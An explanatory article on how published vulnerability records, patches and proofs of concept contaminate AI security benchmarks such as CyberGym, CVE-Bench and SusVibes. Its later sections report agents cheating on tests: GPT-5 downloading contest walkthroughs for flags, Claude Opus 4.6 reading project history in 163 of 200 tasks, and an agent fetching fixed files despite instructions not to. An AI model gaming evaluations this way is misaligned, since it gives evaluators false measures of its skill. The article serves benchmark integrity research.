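# Contamination of AI security benchmarks by published vulnerability records and patches

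## How published vulnerabilities become benchmark tasks

A security benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack or defend software. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code, much of it from the public internet. During the test, the model usually works as an agent, meaning that a program around it lets it read files, run commands and try again after a failure. Many of the tasks come from real vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. People have already found, described and fixed these flaws in public, so a model's training data may contain material that gives away all or part of a test answer. Researchers call this contamination.

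Contamination concerns what a model has read in training, whether or not the model later uses it. Using a remembered answer instead of working one out from the code is called recall. Run-time leakage occurs when an agent finds the answer during the test, in the project's history, on the web or in a patched copy of the code on the same machine. It can happen even if the model never saw the vulnerability in training. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains little or nothing, so a vulnerability that became public well after the cutoff should be new to the model.

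### The paper trail of one vulnerability

Log4j is a free component that programmers build into other software to keep logs. A severe flaw in it became public in December 2021. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, traces the flaw to 2013, when the Log4j team accepted a feature from a member of the community. The feature let Log4j look up data through a Java interface called JNDI. Text inside a log message could trigger a lookup, so an attacker who got the right string into a log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. A security engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021.

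The first document about a vulnerability is normally a private report, which only the finder and the maintainers see. It explains the flaw and often includes an input that triggers it. At this stage the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the public does not know about it. Finders usually set a deadline for a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities, gives vendors 90 days to produce a patch and publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch.

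The patch is the code change that fixes the vulnerability. Programmers record it as a commit, which is a dated set of changes with a short message. In an open-source project, anyone can read the commit once it reaches the public repository. Its diff lists the lines removed and added, which show where the flaw is and very often what caused it. For example, if the patch adds a check on the length of a field, the old code lacked one.

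An advisory is a notice from a vendor, project or database that describes a vulnerability, the versions affected and usually the fix. Some advisories include the file, the function and the method of attack, while others have only a short description with no location, according to *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), an account of building a small repair benchmark.

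A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public catalogue entry that gives a known vulnerability a short description and an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the Log4j flaw. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these records with severity scores and links. Even a record of a few sentences can lead straight to the answer. *CVE-Bench* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) reproduces the description of CVE-2019-25066, a flaw in a program called ajenti. The description gives the number of the version that fixes the flaw, states that an exploit is public, and includes the full identifier of the patch commit, so anyone who has it can find the diff with one search.

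A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or short program that triggers a vulnerability, for example by crashing the target. An exploit is an attack that uses the vulnerability to achieve something the attacker wants, such as running code without permission. Security researchers often publish write-ups that explain an exploit step by step. A good write-up explains where the vulnerability is, what causes it, how to trigger it and how to get around any defences, which makes it the most complete kind of published material about a vulnerability that a model can train on.

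In the Log4j case, another party disclosed the flaw before Apache had a public upgrade ready, which set off a race between attackers and defenders. A one-day (or n-day) is a vulnerability that is public, and usually patched, but remains in systems that nobody has updated. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

Vulnerabilities are usually fixed before they are disclosed. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked out the order of events for 593 CVEs in Maven, a package ecosystem for Java. Before the NVD record appeared, 553 of them (about 93%) had been fixed, and users could already download a fixed release for 487. The 593 came from a larger set of 832 CVEs, in which 43% of the fixes were silent, meaning that neither the commit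 nor anything it linked to mentioned a vulnerability. The paper's examples of silent fixes include a commit to Log4j.

Older figures also show that patches often precede disclosure. Li and Paxson, whose study *The Sound of Silence* (2020) summarises, found that developers had committed 70% of security patches before public disclosure. Kroah-Hartman put the average lead at 100 days for Linux kernel bugs with CVE entries. In one group of vulnerabilities in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), disclosure came an average of 756 days after the patch, but that study looked for long delays. *The Sound of Silence* notes a limitation that affects all of these figures, which is that a commit carries the date a developer made it, and the developer may have published it later. The 93% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the fix was public first.

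*Open or Sneaky?* (2021) notes that observant attackers can discover security fixes from commit messages and issue discussions before any advisory appears. Crawlers that gather code for training copy these commits along with everything else. A model whose knowledge cutoff falls between the patch and the vulnerability record may therefore have been trained on the fix, even though the catalogue lists the vulnerability as published after the cutoff.

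### Why benchmark makers want old vulnerabilities

Old vulnerabilities from real projects make realistic benchmark tasks because they sit in the kind of code that attackers and defenders face. Some benchmark makers write their own flawed programs instead, but these are less realistic. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of reproducible vulnerabilities, describes one synthetic collection of 112,000 vulnerabilities in which the average program is 79 lines long. Capture-the-flag puzzles, the contest exercises that many earlier AI tests relied on, are similarly tidy.

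A published vulnerability comes with a known fix, and a grader can check success by running the code. Several large collections of real vulnerabilities instead rely on labels attached to pieces of code, with no way to run anything. Mei and colleagues cite manual checks that found 60% of such labels correct in one collection, 51.7% in another and 25% in a third. A crash is much stronger evidence than a label. But reproducing vulnerabilities is laborious. An earlier team spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing reported CVEs and ended up with 368 working cases.

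Benchmark developers build tasks from these public documents. The vulnerability description becomes the prompt, the code from just before the patch becomes the target, the PoC proves that the task can be solved, and the patch is the answer key. The developers could not grade the task without this material, but all of it may already be in the training data.

### CyberGym, step by step

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have since used CyberGym in their system cards, where they report on a new model's abilities and risks.

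The material for the tasks comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has fuzzed open-source software since 2016. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for errors. The compiler adds checks called sanitizers around the program's memory operations, and these stop the program with an error report when an operation is illegal. When an input causes such a crash, OSS-Fuzz saves the input as a proof of concept (PoC), reports the bug to the developers and keeps testing new versions until the crash no longer occurs.

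That leaves the benchmark maker with a rough date for the fix but no patch. Mei and colleagues give the example of a bug in the image-processing program ImageMagick. The maintainers fixed it the day after OSS-Fuzz found it, but the commit at which OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix was only a small update to the change log. The patch was one of 14 commits, which together touched 83 files. The benchmark maker can find it by binary search, building the version in the middle of the range and running the PoC on it. If the program still crashes, the patch came later; if not, the patch is this commit or an earlier one. Each build halves the range, so 14 candidates take about four builds. Building is the hard part, because an old version of ImageMagick needs matching old versions of some 15 other components. ARVO automates this work, and 89.4% of the patches it locates are correct. It supplied 1,368 of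 CyberGym's cases. Wang, Shi and colleagues added 139 newer ones, partly to allow a date split, which compares a model's scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff.

Once the benchmark's developers had the patch commit, they had the old code, the new code, the PoC and the diff. To produce a description, they had the language model GPT-4.1 reword the commit message. They told it to keep the meaning and any necessary function and file names, and to leave out bug numbers and any account of how to repair the flaw. The agent being tested therefore reads a paraphrase of a message from the project's public history. The median length of these descriptions is 24 words.

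The team used GPT-4.1 to remove cases whose commit message was too vague ("Fix illegal memory access") or covered several fixes, and to keep those whose message gave at least a location. They then reran every PoC on both versions and removed duplicates. Two team members checked a sample of 300 cases, half of which the filter had kept, and found that 4% of the kept cases lacked the detail needed to locate the flaw. The remaining cases date from January 2017 to 21 April 2025 and are mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines in a single file.

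The agent must write a proof of concept (PoC), an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. Testing the patched version helps tie the crash to the right flaw, because an input that crashes both versions has either hit something else or shown that the patch was incomplete (some of the new discoveries made with CyberGym began this way). The check applies only to the input, so a PoC passes whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

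CyberGym has four levels, which differ in what the agent receives:

- Level 0: the old, vulnerable code and nothing else.
- Level 1: the code and the description. This is the standard test, and the one behind most published scores.
- Level 2: in addition, the error output from running the real PoC, with the functions and line numbers at which the program crashed.
- Level 3: in addition, the diff of the patch and the whole patched code, as an attacker would have them in a one-day situation.

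In one successful run at level 1, the description gave the name of a function, `ReadMNGImage`, and the condition for the crash: a certain block in an MNG image file must be shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function, worked out the structure of the block and found a sample MNG file among the project's own tests. Its first attempt caused no crash. It then added one null byte, and the program read past the end of its memory.

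The extra information makes a large difference. GPT-4.1, working as an agent, reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, and did better still with the crash output and the patch. Contamination could therefore raise level 1 scores, because a model that has memorized the patch already has part of the level 3 material.

A search for CVE numbers would miss some of this material. Mei and colleagues point out that most bugs in open-source software never get a CVE record. Many OSS-Fuzz bugs don't have one either, but they are just as public. In its *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, OSS-Fuzz commits to opening each report after 90 days or once the fix is released, whichever comes first. The patch is in the project's repository in any case. ARVO packages the vulnerable program, the fixed program and the crashing input so that anyone can download and run them with one command.

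### The web CVE-Bench and its "zero-day setting"

In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) test for successful attacks, rather than just crashes, on web applications such as WordPress sites. They took 40 vulnerabilities from the NVD, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and rated critical, meaning a severity of at least 9 out of 10. For each one, they set up the vulnerable application in an isolated environment and wrote a reference exploit to prove that an attack was possible. This took them 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability.

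The agent may reach any one of eight goals: make the site unresponsive, read secret files, create a file on the server, read the database, change the database, log in as administrator, raise an ordinary user's privileges, or make the server send a request to a forbidden address. A grading program on the server checks for traces of the attack, such as a particular new file or a change to a database table.

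The patch for CVE-2024-4223, a flaw in a WordPress plugin for online courses called Tutor LMS, reveals more than the NVD description. According to the description, the plugin fails to check permissions in "multiple functions" in versions up to 2.7.0, so strangers can add, modify or delete data. The description does not include the location of those functions. Zhu and colleagues used the published patch to find the vulnerable page of the site, then wrote an attack that bypasses the login and deletes database entries.

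The benchmark gives the agent the NVD description in its one-day setting, but only the application's address, the eight goals and the rules in its zero-day setting. The name "zero-day" is misleading, because none of the 40 flaws was a zero-day by the time of the test. Each had a public record, and some had public patches and PoCs, which Zhu and colleagues used where they could. Leaving the description out of the prompt does not remove its influence on a model that was trained on it. The original results show little about how much the description helps. The best agents succeeded on 13% of tasks with it, given five attempts, and the write-up of Kang's talk *CVE-Bench* gives 10% for the zero-day setting, a difference of about one task out of 40.

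Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* registry notes that the team keeps its reference exploits private to prevent contamination. This protects the team's own exploits but has no effect on PoCs that other people published for the same CVEs. Held-out tasks offer more protection because their makers keep the test tasks themselves private.

A score on CVE-Bench can't be interpreted without knowing which benchmark the writer means, because at least two other benchmarks, both about repair, share the name. Wang, Liu and Xiao built theirs from 509 CVEs in 120 repositories, and *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* presents another with 20 CVEs in Python projects. *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, cites two projects called CVE-Bench and distinguishes them with small symbols.

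### Four different tasks

These benchmarks ask for four kinds of work, and published material helps with each in its own way.

| Task | What the agent must produce | How a grader can check it | Published document closest to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The flaw itself, starting from code without a description | Comparison with the known flaw, or a crash | Advisory or CVE record |
| Reproducing | A PoC for a flaw that the prompt describes | Crash before the patch, no crash after it | PoC |
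| Exploiting | A working attack | Evidence of the attacker's gain, such as a new file on the server | Exploit write-up |
| Fixing | A patch | Tests that the attack fails and the program still works | Patch |

At CyberGym's level 0, the agent has to find a vulnerability, and at level 1 it has to reproduce one. In the web CVE-Bench and in ExploitGym, a 2026 benchmark that *CWE-bench* (2026) cites, the agent has to exploit a vulnerability. In the web CVE-Bench's zero-day setting, it has to find the vulnerability first. *PatchEval* (2025) tests whether agents can fix vulnerabilities, using 1,000 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python. For 230 of them, it provides an environment that runs both security tests and functionality tests. The functionality tests are needed because an agent could pass the security tests by deleting the vulnerable feature.

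Scores on one task do not carry over to another. On the 200 vulnerabilities in *SEC-bench*, the best agents of mid-2025 fixed up to 34% and produced a working proof of concept (PoC) for at most 18%. Part of that gap may exist because PoCs are harder to produce, since a patch can be a single added check while a PoC has to make a large program reach the flaw. The two tasks also differ in what a model could have memorised. Almost every vulnerability in these benchmarks has a public patch, which is a complete answer to the fixing task. For the reproducing task, the patch shows where the flaw is, but the agent still has to build an input that triggers it.

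## How a published record can raise a score

A public document can raise a model's score only if it contains something the task requires and the model can still use that information after training. Models retain a usable memory of some training documents and hardly any of others.

### What each document gives away

Fixing tasks are the easiest to contaminate, because the answer is the patch. A model can learn the patch without seeing the commit, since every copy of the project made after the fix contains the repaired code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models, for the patches from six benchmarks of ordinary software bugs. They found about 70% of the patches and more than 85% of the projects. *PatchEval* acknowledges the same risk for its CVEs, which also come from public code.

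Stricter grading does not remove the advantage of remembering a published patch and may increase it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a flaw in the PHP function `range()`, which crashed on `range(9.9, [])`. One possible fix rejects every mixture of types, while the PHP developers' fix still accepts legitimate mixtures such as `range(9.9, '0')`. Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but only the developers' fix passes the new test they committed with it. A model that remembers the official patch therefore passes with or without the new test, while a model that works out its own fix can fail when the new test is included.

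For finding tasks, the advisory comes closest to giving the answer, because it can reduce a search through hundreds of thousands of lines to a check of one function. *AgentXploit* (2026) presents a benchmark of 72 vulnerabilities in 12 projects. In the mode that tests finding, the prompt leaves out CVE and issue identifiers, descriptions, target functions, exploit strings, discussions of the patch and the conditions for success. This is a good list of what can reveal a flaw, but a model may have read the same information in training, as with the web CVE-Bench's zero-day setting.

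Some documents help with several tasks. Companies with bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and *BountyBench* (2025) quotes one such report. The report's title describes a bug that lets someone delete any organisation's project. The report also gives the bug's location, lines 67 to 87 of a file called `index.ts`, and the steps for reproducing the attack. The location answers a task of finding the bug, and the steps nearly answer a task of exploiting it.

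When a task asks an agent to reproduce a vulnerability, a PoC is the answer, but it is often hard for a model to memorise. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find, reproduce and patch flaws, contains 920 vulnerabilities. Their PoCs have a median size of 523 bytes and a maximum of about one megabyte. PoCs for C and C++ programs are often binary files, which a model trained mainly on text may never have seen. PoCs for Go and Rust are usually short programs, which reveal more because they show which function to call and with what input. When Le and colleagues put PoCs in the prompt of a fixing task, agents stopped the crash much more often with source-code PoCs than with binary ones. Many flaws have no public source-code PoC, and Le and colleagues had to write one for 37 of the 62 Go vulnerabilities in their dataset.

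Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that contamination should matter little in CyberGym, because the complex reasoning needed to reproduce a flaw is not public. That is a good reason to doubt that models recall solutions word for word, but a model can remember where the flaw is and work out the rest. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses only level 1 of CyberGym because the crash output at level 2 and the patch at level 3 leak parts of the solution. The gains at those levels give a rough upper limit on how much remembering the same document could raise a score, because an agent with the patch in its prompt has every line of it, while a model that read it in training may remember it only vaguely.

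For exploitation tasks, the most useful document is a write-up. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Google's JavaScript engine. The agent receives a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw, and must develop it into a working exploit. Remembering the PoC therefore doesn't help, but remembering a write-up could supply the missing steps. The benchmark also varies the security protections on each target, so a remembered exploit may fail because it was written for a different configuration.

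### Full recall, partial recall and skill

Recall comes in degrees. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested for it with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They showed each model an issue a few statements at a time, without the code, and human experts checked its replies for details that the prompt had not yet revealed. The experts sorted the results into four groups:

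- no useful recall
- recall of the affected file or symbol, such as a function name
- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of the patch itself or of details from the tests

Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall at the level of the patch or tests on more than 18%. Lower levels of recall are harder to interpret, because a model that has learned how a project is organised can sometimes predict the right file from the issue alone.

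Remembering only part of a published record can still help an agent a lot. In a large project, knowing which function is vulnerable removes most of the search. The agent then reads the code, tests its ideas and submits its own work, which need not match any part of the published answer.

Familiarity with a project helps a model even when it remembers nothing about the particular flaw. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied repair tasks in *CVE-Factory* and found that Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 on average for vulnerabilities published before its release, and at step 10.3 for later ones. They attribute the difference to familiarity with the older codebases and think the models may not have memorised the exact patches.

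General knowledge of bug types is a legitimate skill. A model should know that a missing length check can cause a buffer overflow, just as a human expert does. One way to distinguish this skill from recall is to ask whether the knowledge would help with unpublished code, as an understanding of buffer overflows would but a memory of one patch would not. Familiarity with a public project falls in between, since it helps with new flaws in that project but not with a company's private software. A benchmark built on famous projects therefore overstates how well a model would do on private code, even if the model has never seen any of the test's patches.

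### Why a model can read an answer and still fail

A model cannot repeat most of what it reads. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 mathematics problems, with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as well as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

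Reading a text leaves a trace well before it changes a score. Even one copy made the correct solutions far more predictable to almost all of the models, yet they still could not produce them. Several other factors weakened recall:

- **More fresh data.** Further training on new text diluted the effect of the copies.
- **Longer answers.** A model has to reproduce a long solution without drifting away from it.
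- **More randomness.** Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. With ten copies or fewer, it only halved them.

The gains also vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the threshold of about 100 copies probably does not apply to frontier models.

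Some published vulnerabilities are written about far more than others. The Log4j flaw appears in many advisories and articles, while a minor OSS-Fuzz bug may have only a bug report and a commit with a vague message. Copies of a project also add some repetition. In the Java benchmarks that Wu and colleagues studied, around 10% of the patches were gone from the project's current code but still in The Stack v2, mainly because The Stack v2 also held older copies of the project.

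A model must also connect what it remembers to the task. Wu and colleagues examined 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the ten best entries all failed, even though the patches had probably been in the models' training data. In 16 of them, the models changed the wrong part of the code, and in 8 they fixed only part of the bug. One bug in the web framework Django needed a one-line change to the function `_get_timezone_name`, but the model rewrote a different function that also handled time zones.

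### Training on tasks made from CVE records

Developers can also train a model on published vulnerabilities after its main training. They turn the records into runnable tasks, let a model attempt them and train on the attempts. CVE-Factory, built by Luo and colleagues, automates the creation of these tasks. One agent collects the details behind a CVE record, another writes the task, the tests and a reference fix, and a third builds the environment without access to the tests or the fix. Other agents then check that the security test fails on the vulnerable program and passes on the repaired one. Building each task takes 48 minutes on average, far less than Zhu and colleagues needed to set up each vulnerability by hand.

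Luo and colleagues used the system to make a training set and a test, LiveCVEBench, which has 190 repair tasks. For training, they made more than 1,000 environments and recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working in them. They trained Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model, on up to 4,000 of these recordings. For comparison, they trained another copy on 4,000 recordings from SETA, a collection of general command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench, in the last column below, tests general command-line work.

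| Training of Qwen3-32B | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| 4,000 SETA recordings | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| 3,000 CVE recordings | 31.1% | 19.8% | 31.3% |
| 4,000 CVE recordings | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |

Most of the improvement looks like real skill. General command-line practice alone produced more than half of the gain on LiveCVEBench. After training, the model also took about 58 steps per task instead of 16 and tested its fixes before submitting them. The 3,000 training recordings covered only Python, JavaScript and Go, yet the model improved in PHP and went from 0 to 6 solved tasks in C.

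The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gain comes from facts about particular projects. Luo and colleagues state that the 300 CVEs they added for the larger training set do not overlap with any test set, but different CVEs can come from the same project. The recordings could also pass on facts that Claude Opus 4.5 memorized.

The larger risk is that other developers make training tasks from the same public list that benchmark makers use. A model might then be trained on the same task it is later tested on, in nearly the same format and over several rounds. This resembles the heavy repetition in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues more than it resembles a patch appearing once in a web crawl. If a developer's stated knowledge cutoff covers only the main training, it will not reveal this additional training.

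### A simple formula for inflation

Suppose that a model would solve a share *p* of a benchmark's tasks without any exposure to the answers. A share *e* of the tasks is exposed, meaning that helpful material about them was in the training data. Let *r* be the chance that exposure turns a failure into a success. The model solves *p* of the unexposed tasks. On the exposed tasks, it solves *p* anyway and also rescues a share *r* of the remaining 1 − *p*. Its score on the whole benchmark is then:

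score = *p* + *e* · *r* · (1 − *p*)

If *p* = 0.30, *r* = 0.20 and 40% of the tasks are exposed, the score is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.70, or 35.6%. If the developer then trains an equally skilled model on more recent data, and the later cutoff raises the exposed share to 90%, the score rises by seven percentage points to 42.6%.

The size of this false gain depends heavily on the other two numbers. The table shows how many points a score gains from the same rise in exposure, from 40% to 90%.

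| Score without exposure (*p*) | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.20 | *r* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9.0 | 22.5 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A strong model fails fewer tasks, so contamination has fewer failures to turn into successes and adds less to its score. Wu and colleagues recalculated SWE-bench Verified scores after removing tasks whose patches a model had probably seen. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 42.5% of its score, while the best entries using three 2025 models (Doubao-Seed, Claude 4 and GPT-5) lost only 5% to 10%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better, and these models do solve far more unseen tasks. That alone would shrink the loss, even if exposure still turned the same share of failures (*r*) into successes. Estimates from the published counts, adjusted for the higher share of hard tasks in the cleaned set, put *r* at about 0.12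 for GPT-4 and between 0.09 and 0.19 for the three newer models. These estimates are rough and concern ordinary bugs, but they show no clear fall in *r*.

The formula makes several assumptions that can fail:

- **Exposed and unexposed tasks are equally hard.** Older vulnerabilities may differ from new ones in language, type and project, so a gap between the two groups may have nothing to do with memory.
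- **Exposure never hurts.** A half-remembered patch could send an agent to the wrong function.
- **One value of *r* fits every task.** A famous flaw is easier to remember than an obscure one. The value also depends on the prompt, because remembering an advisory is worth little when the agent has just received its contents.
- **A task is either exposed or not.** In practice, a model may have seen the patch a hundred times, the advisory once and the PoC never.
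- **Exposure leaves skill unchanged.** Training on CVE tasks can raise *p* and *r* together, and the formula cannot separate the two from a single score.

### Measuring the effect of exposure

Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked tasks is not enough to determine *r*. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples. But leaked tasks may also be easier or come from better-known projects. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers need to compare results on the same task with and without it.

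In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used 2,048 newly made groups of tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task shows a key and four possible values, only one of which makes the program behave correctly. Nothing in the task shows which one, so a model without the answer can only guess and should be right 25% of the time. Singh ran all four versions of each program to confirm that exactly one passed every hidden test.

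Singh then split the tasks in half and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model, each on the answers to one half. Each adapter served as the unexposed comparison on the other half. The training data repeated each record 32 times. Singh ran the experiment on Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B and sampled 16 answers for every version of a task.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Implied *r* |
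|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 0.06 |

All four gains are statistically significant. The last column divides each gain by the share of unexposed answers that were wrong, to match how the formula uses *r*. If *r* were 0.04 to 0.14 instead of 0.20, the seven-point false gain in the earlier example would shrink to between 1.5 and 5 points.

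These values should not be applied directly to a security benchmark, however. Singh measured the effect of deliberate extra training, which may work differently from incidental exposure to a patch on the web. The adapters also ran at reduced strength, with scales between 0.28 and 0.44, and other settings would probably have produced different gains. Reasoning could not solve the tasks, so the experiment did not test how a partial memory helps an agent that can work out the rest.

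LeakScale shows that rewording a task may not remove the effect. The gains were almost as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and they remained between 2.8 and 5.6 points after changes to the names in the database or program. But rewording eliminated the gains in the mathematics experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. The difference is probably because Singh's reworded tasks kept the same key, and the model only had to recall one short value. A function name can act as such a key in a security task. CyberGym's reworded descriptions keep names such as `ReadMNGImage`, which may be all a model needs to recall the patch.

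## Signs of remembered fixes and exploits in agents' work

The program that runs an agent on a task keeps a transcript of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote. In a transcript audit, a person or another language model compares this transcript with the finished patch or exploit and looks for knowledge that the task did not supply. Auditors can sometimes tell this way whether the model remembered a particular answer, which they cannot tell from a score.

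### Details that reasoning cannot supply

The strongest signs that an agent remembered a fix or exploit are often details that don't affect how the code runs. Two competent programmers may add the same length check, but they are very unlikely to explain it in the same long comment with the same typo. A CVE number in the agent's work is also strong evidence if it appears in neither the prompt nor the code the agent was given, because nobody can work out that number by reading a program.

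In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) gives several examples from tests of that model for Endor Labs, a software security company. In a patch for python-rsa, an encryption library, the model cited CVE-2020-13757 in a comment, although that number was not in the task description or the code. In a patch for Jinja, a tool for filling in web page templates, it included the official fix's notes on changes in versions 3.1.3 and 3.1.4.

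If an agent writes a complete fix before opening the relevant file, it cannot have got the fix from reading that file. In a task from NumPy, a library for numerical work, Fable 5 read one file and then wrote 34 lines that matched the official fix character for character, including the comments.

### Answers found during the test

A reviewer has to rule out run-time leakage before attributing a match to recall. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, calls such leakage "solution contamination". In a 2025 account of cheating in its own tests, CAISI defines it as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluators intended and what the agent would have in the real situation.

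CAISI found examples in Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking contests. The answer to each puzzle is a secret string called a flag, and many contestants have published walkthroughs. GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for "HTB", the letters that flags in that contest start with, and submitted the string it found. CAISI found three such solutions by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. CAISI checked each case by hand but warns that its search tool may have missed others. Agents also found a flag that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file.

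Run-time leakage is easier to prove than recall because the agent usually has to run a command to get the answer, and the command is in the transcript. Recall happens inside the model, so a reviewer has to infer it from the finished work.

### SusVibes

The largest published audits of this kind use SusVibes, a benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that tests whether agents write secure code. "Vibe coding" means describing the desired software to an AI and accepting the result with little review.

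To make a task, Zhao and colleagues start from a commit that fixed a vulnerability in a Python project. They go back to the version before the fix and have an agent delete the whole feature that contained the flaw. Another agent then writes a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested has to write the feature, and two sets of tests grade its work:

- **Functional tests**, which the project already had, check that the feature works.
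- **Security tests**, which mostly come from the commit that fixed the vulnerability, check that the old flaw is absent.

A solution counts as secure only if it passes both. The official solutions average 175 lines, about 30 of which belong to the security fix.

Zhao and colleagues narrowed about 20,000 vulnerability records to 200 tasks. They later checked the security tests by hand, rewrote some that required one particular implementation, and kept 186 tasks. Endor Labs used the earlier set of 200 in its audits.

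Deleting the feature from the vulnerable version keeps the fix out of the task, but a model may still remember the feature, since both versions are public. A model that remembers the fixed version can pass both the functional and the security tests, while one that remembers the vulnerable version would pass only the functional tests. Recall of the vulnerable version could therefore raise the functional score without raising the security score.

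### How the Endor Labs audit works

In early 2026, Endor Labs began testing combinations of models and agent programs, such as Claude Code and Cursor, on SusVibes. Some of the first security scores were implausibly high. Each task came with the project's full history, including the commit with the fix. On a task from requests-kerberos, a login library, an agent recovered four missing functions with only three commands.

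The worst case was Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent program called SWE-Agent. Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, confirmed that it had used the history in 163 of 200 tasks. The audit lowered its security score from 64% to 1.5%. The corrected score is probably too low, because Compagna counted all 163 solutions as failures, and the agent might have solved some of those tasks unaided. In later runs under stricter rules, the same model scored about 8% in two other agent programs. If 8% reflects its skill, leakage accounted for most of the 64%.

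Compagna then hid the history and told agents not to look for existing fixes. Some agents had meanwhile found other ways to get them. On a task from Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts, an agent downloaded the repaired file from GitHub and submitted a patch identical to the official one.

The audit searches for suspicious solutions with automated checks:

- **Transcript:** did the agent run commands that read the project's history or fetched code from the web?
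- **Similarity:** how closely does the patch match the official fix?
- **Trap tests:** did the agent pass a test that is very hard to pass honestly?

The traps come from a defect in the benchmark. In 21 of the 200 tasks, Compagna found security tests so strict that a good fix would usually fail. One Jinja test, for example, requires an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". One agent's fix blocked the attack, arguably more thoroughly than the official patch, but failed because its error message was worded differently. An agent that passes such a test has probably copied the official patch or remembered it. Compagna kept these tasks as traps and left them out of the scores, which cover the other 179 tasks.

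A language model then reviews every suspicious solution, along with the transcript, the task and the official patch, and decides whether the agent cheated. Compagna counts recall as cheating, even though a human programmer may use anything they remember, because the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning about the code.

### The June 2026 audit

The April version of the audit had no separate check for recall. By June, Compagna had added one, along with a check for fixed copies left on the test machine, and re-examined runs of 17 combinations of models and agent programs. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports 182 confirmed cases of cheating:

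| How the agent got the fix | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Training recall | 137 |
| Project history or the web | 39 |
| Fixed copy in the workspace | 6 |

With 200 tasks per combination, the 137 cases of recall make up about 4% of all runs. Claude models had most of the confirmed cases, including 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The top three entries in the ranking, all GPT models, had between two and seven each. The counts in the ranking add up to 202 instead of 182, and Compagna does not explain the difference. The extra cases may come from the trap tasks, which do not count towards scores.

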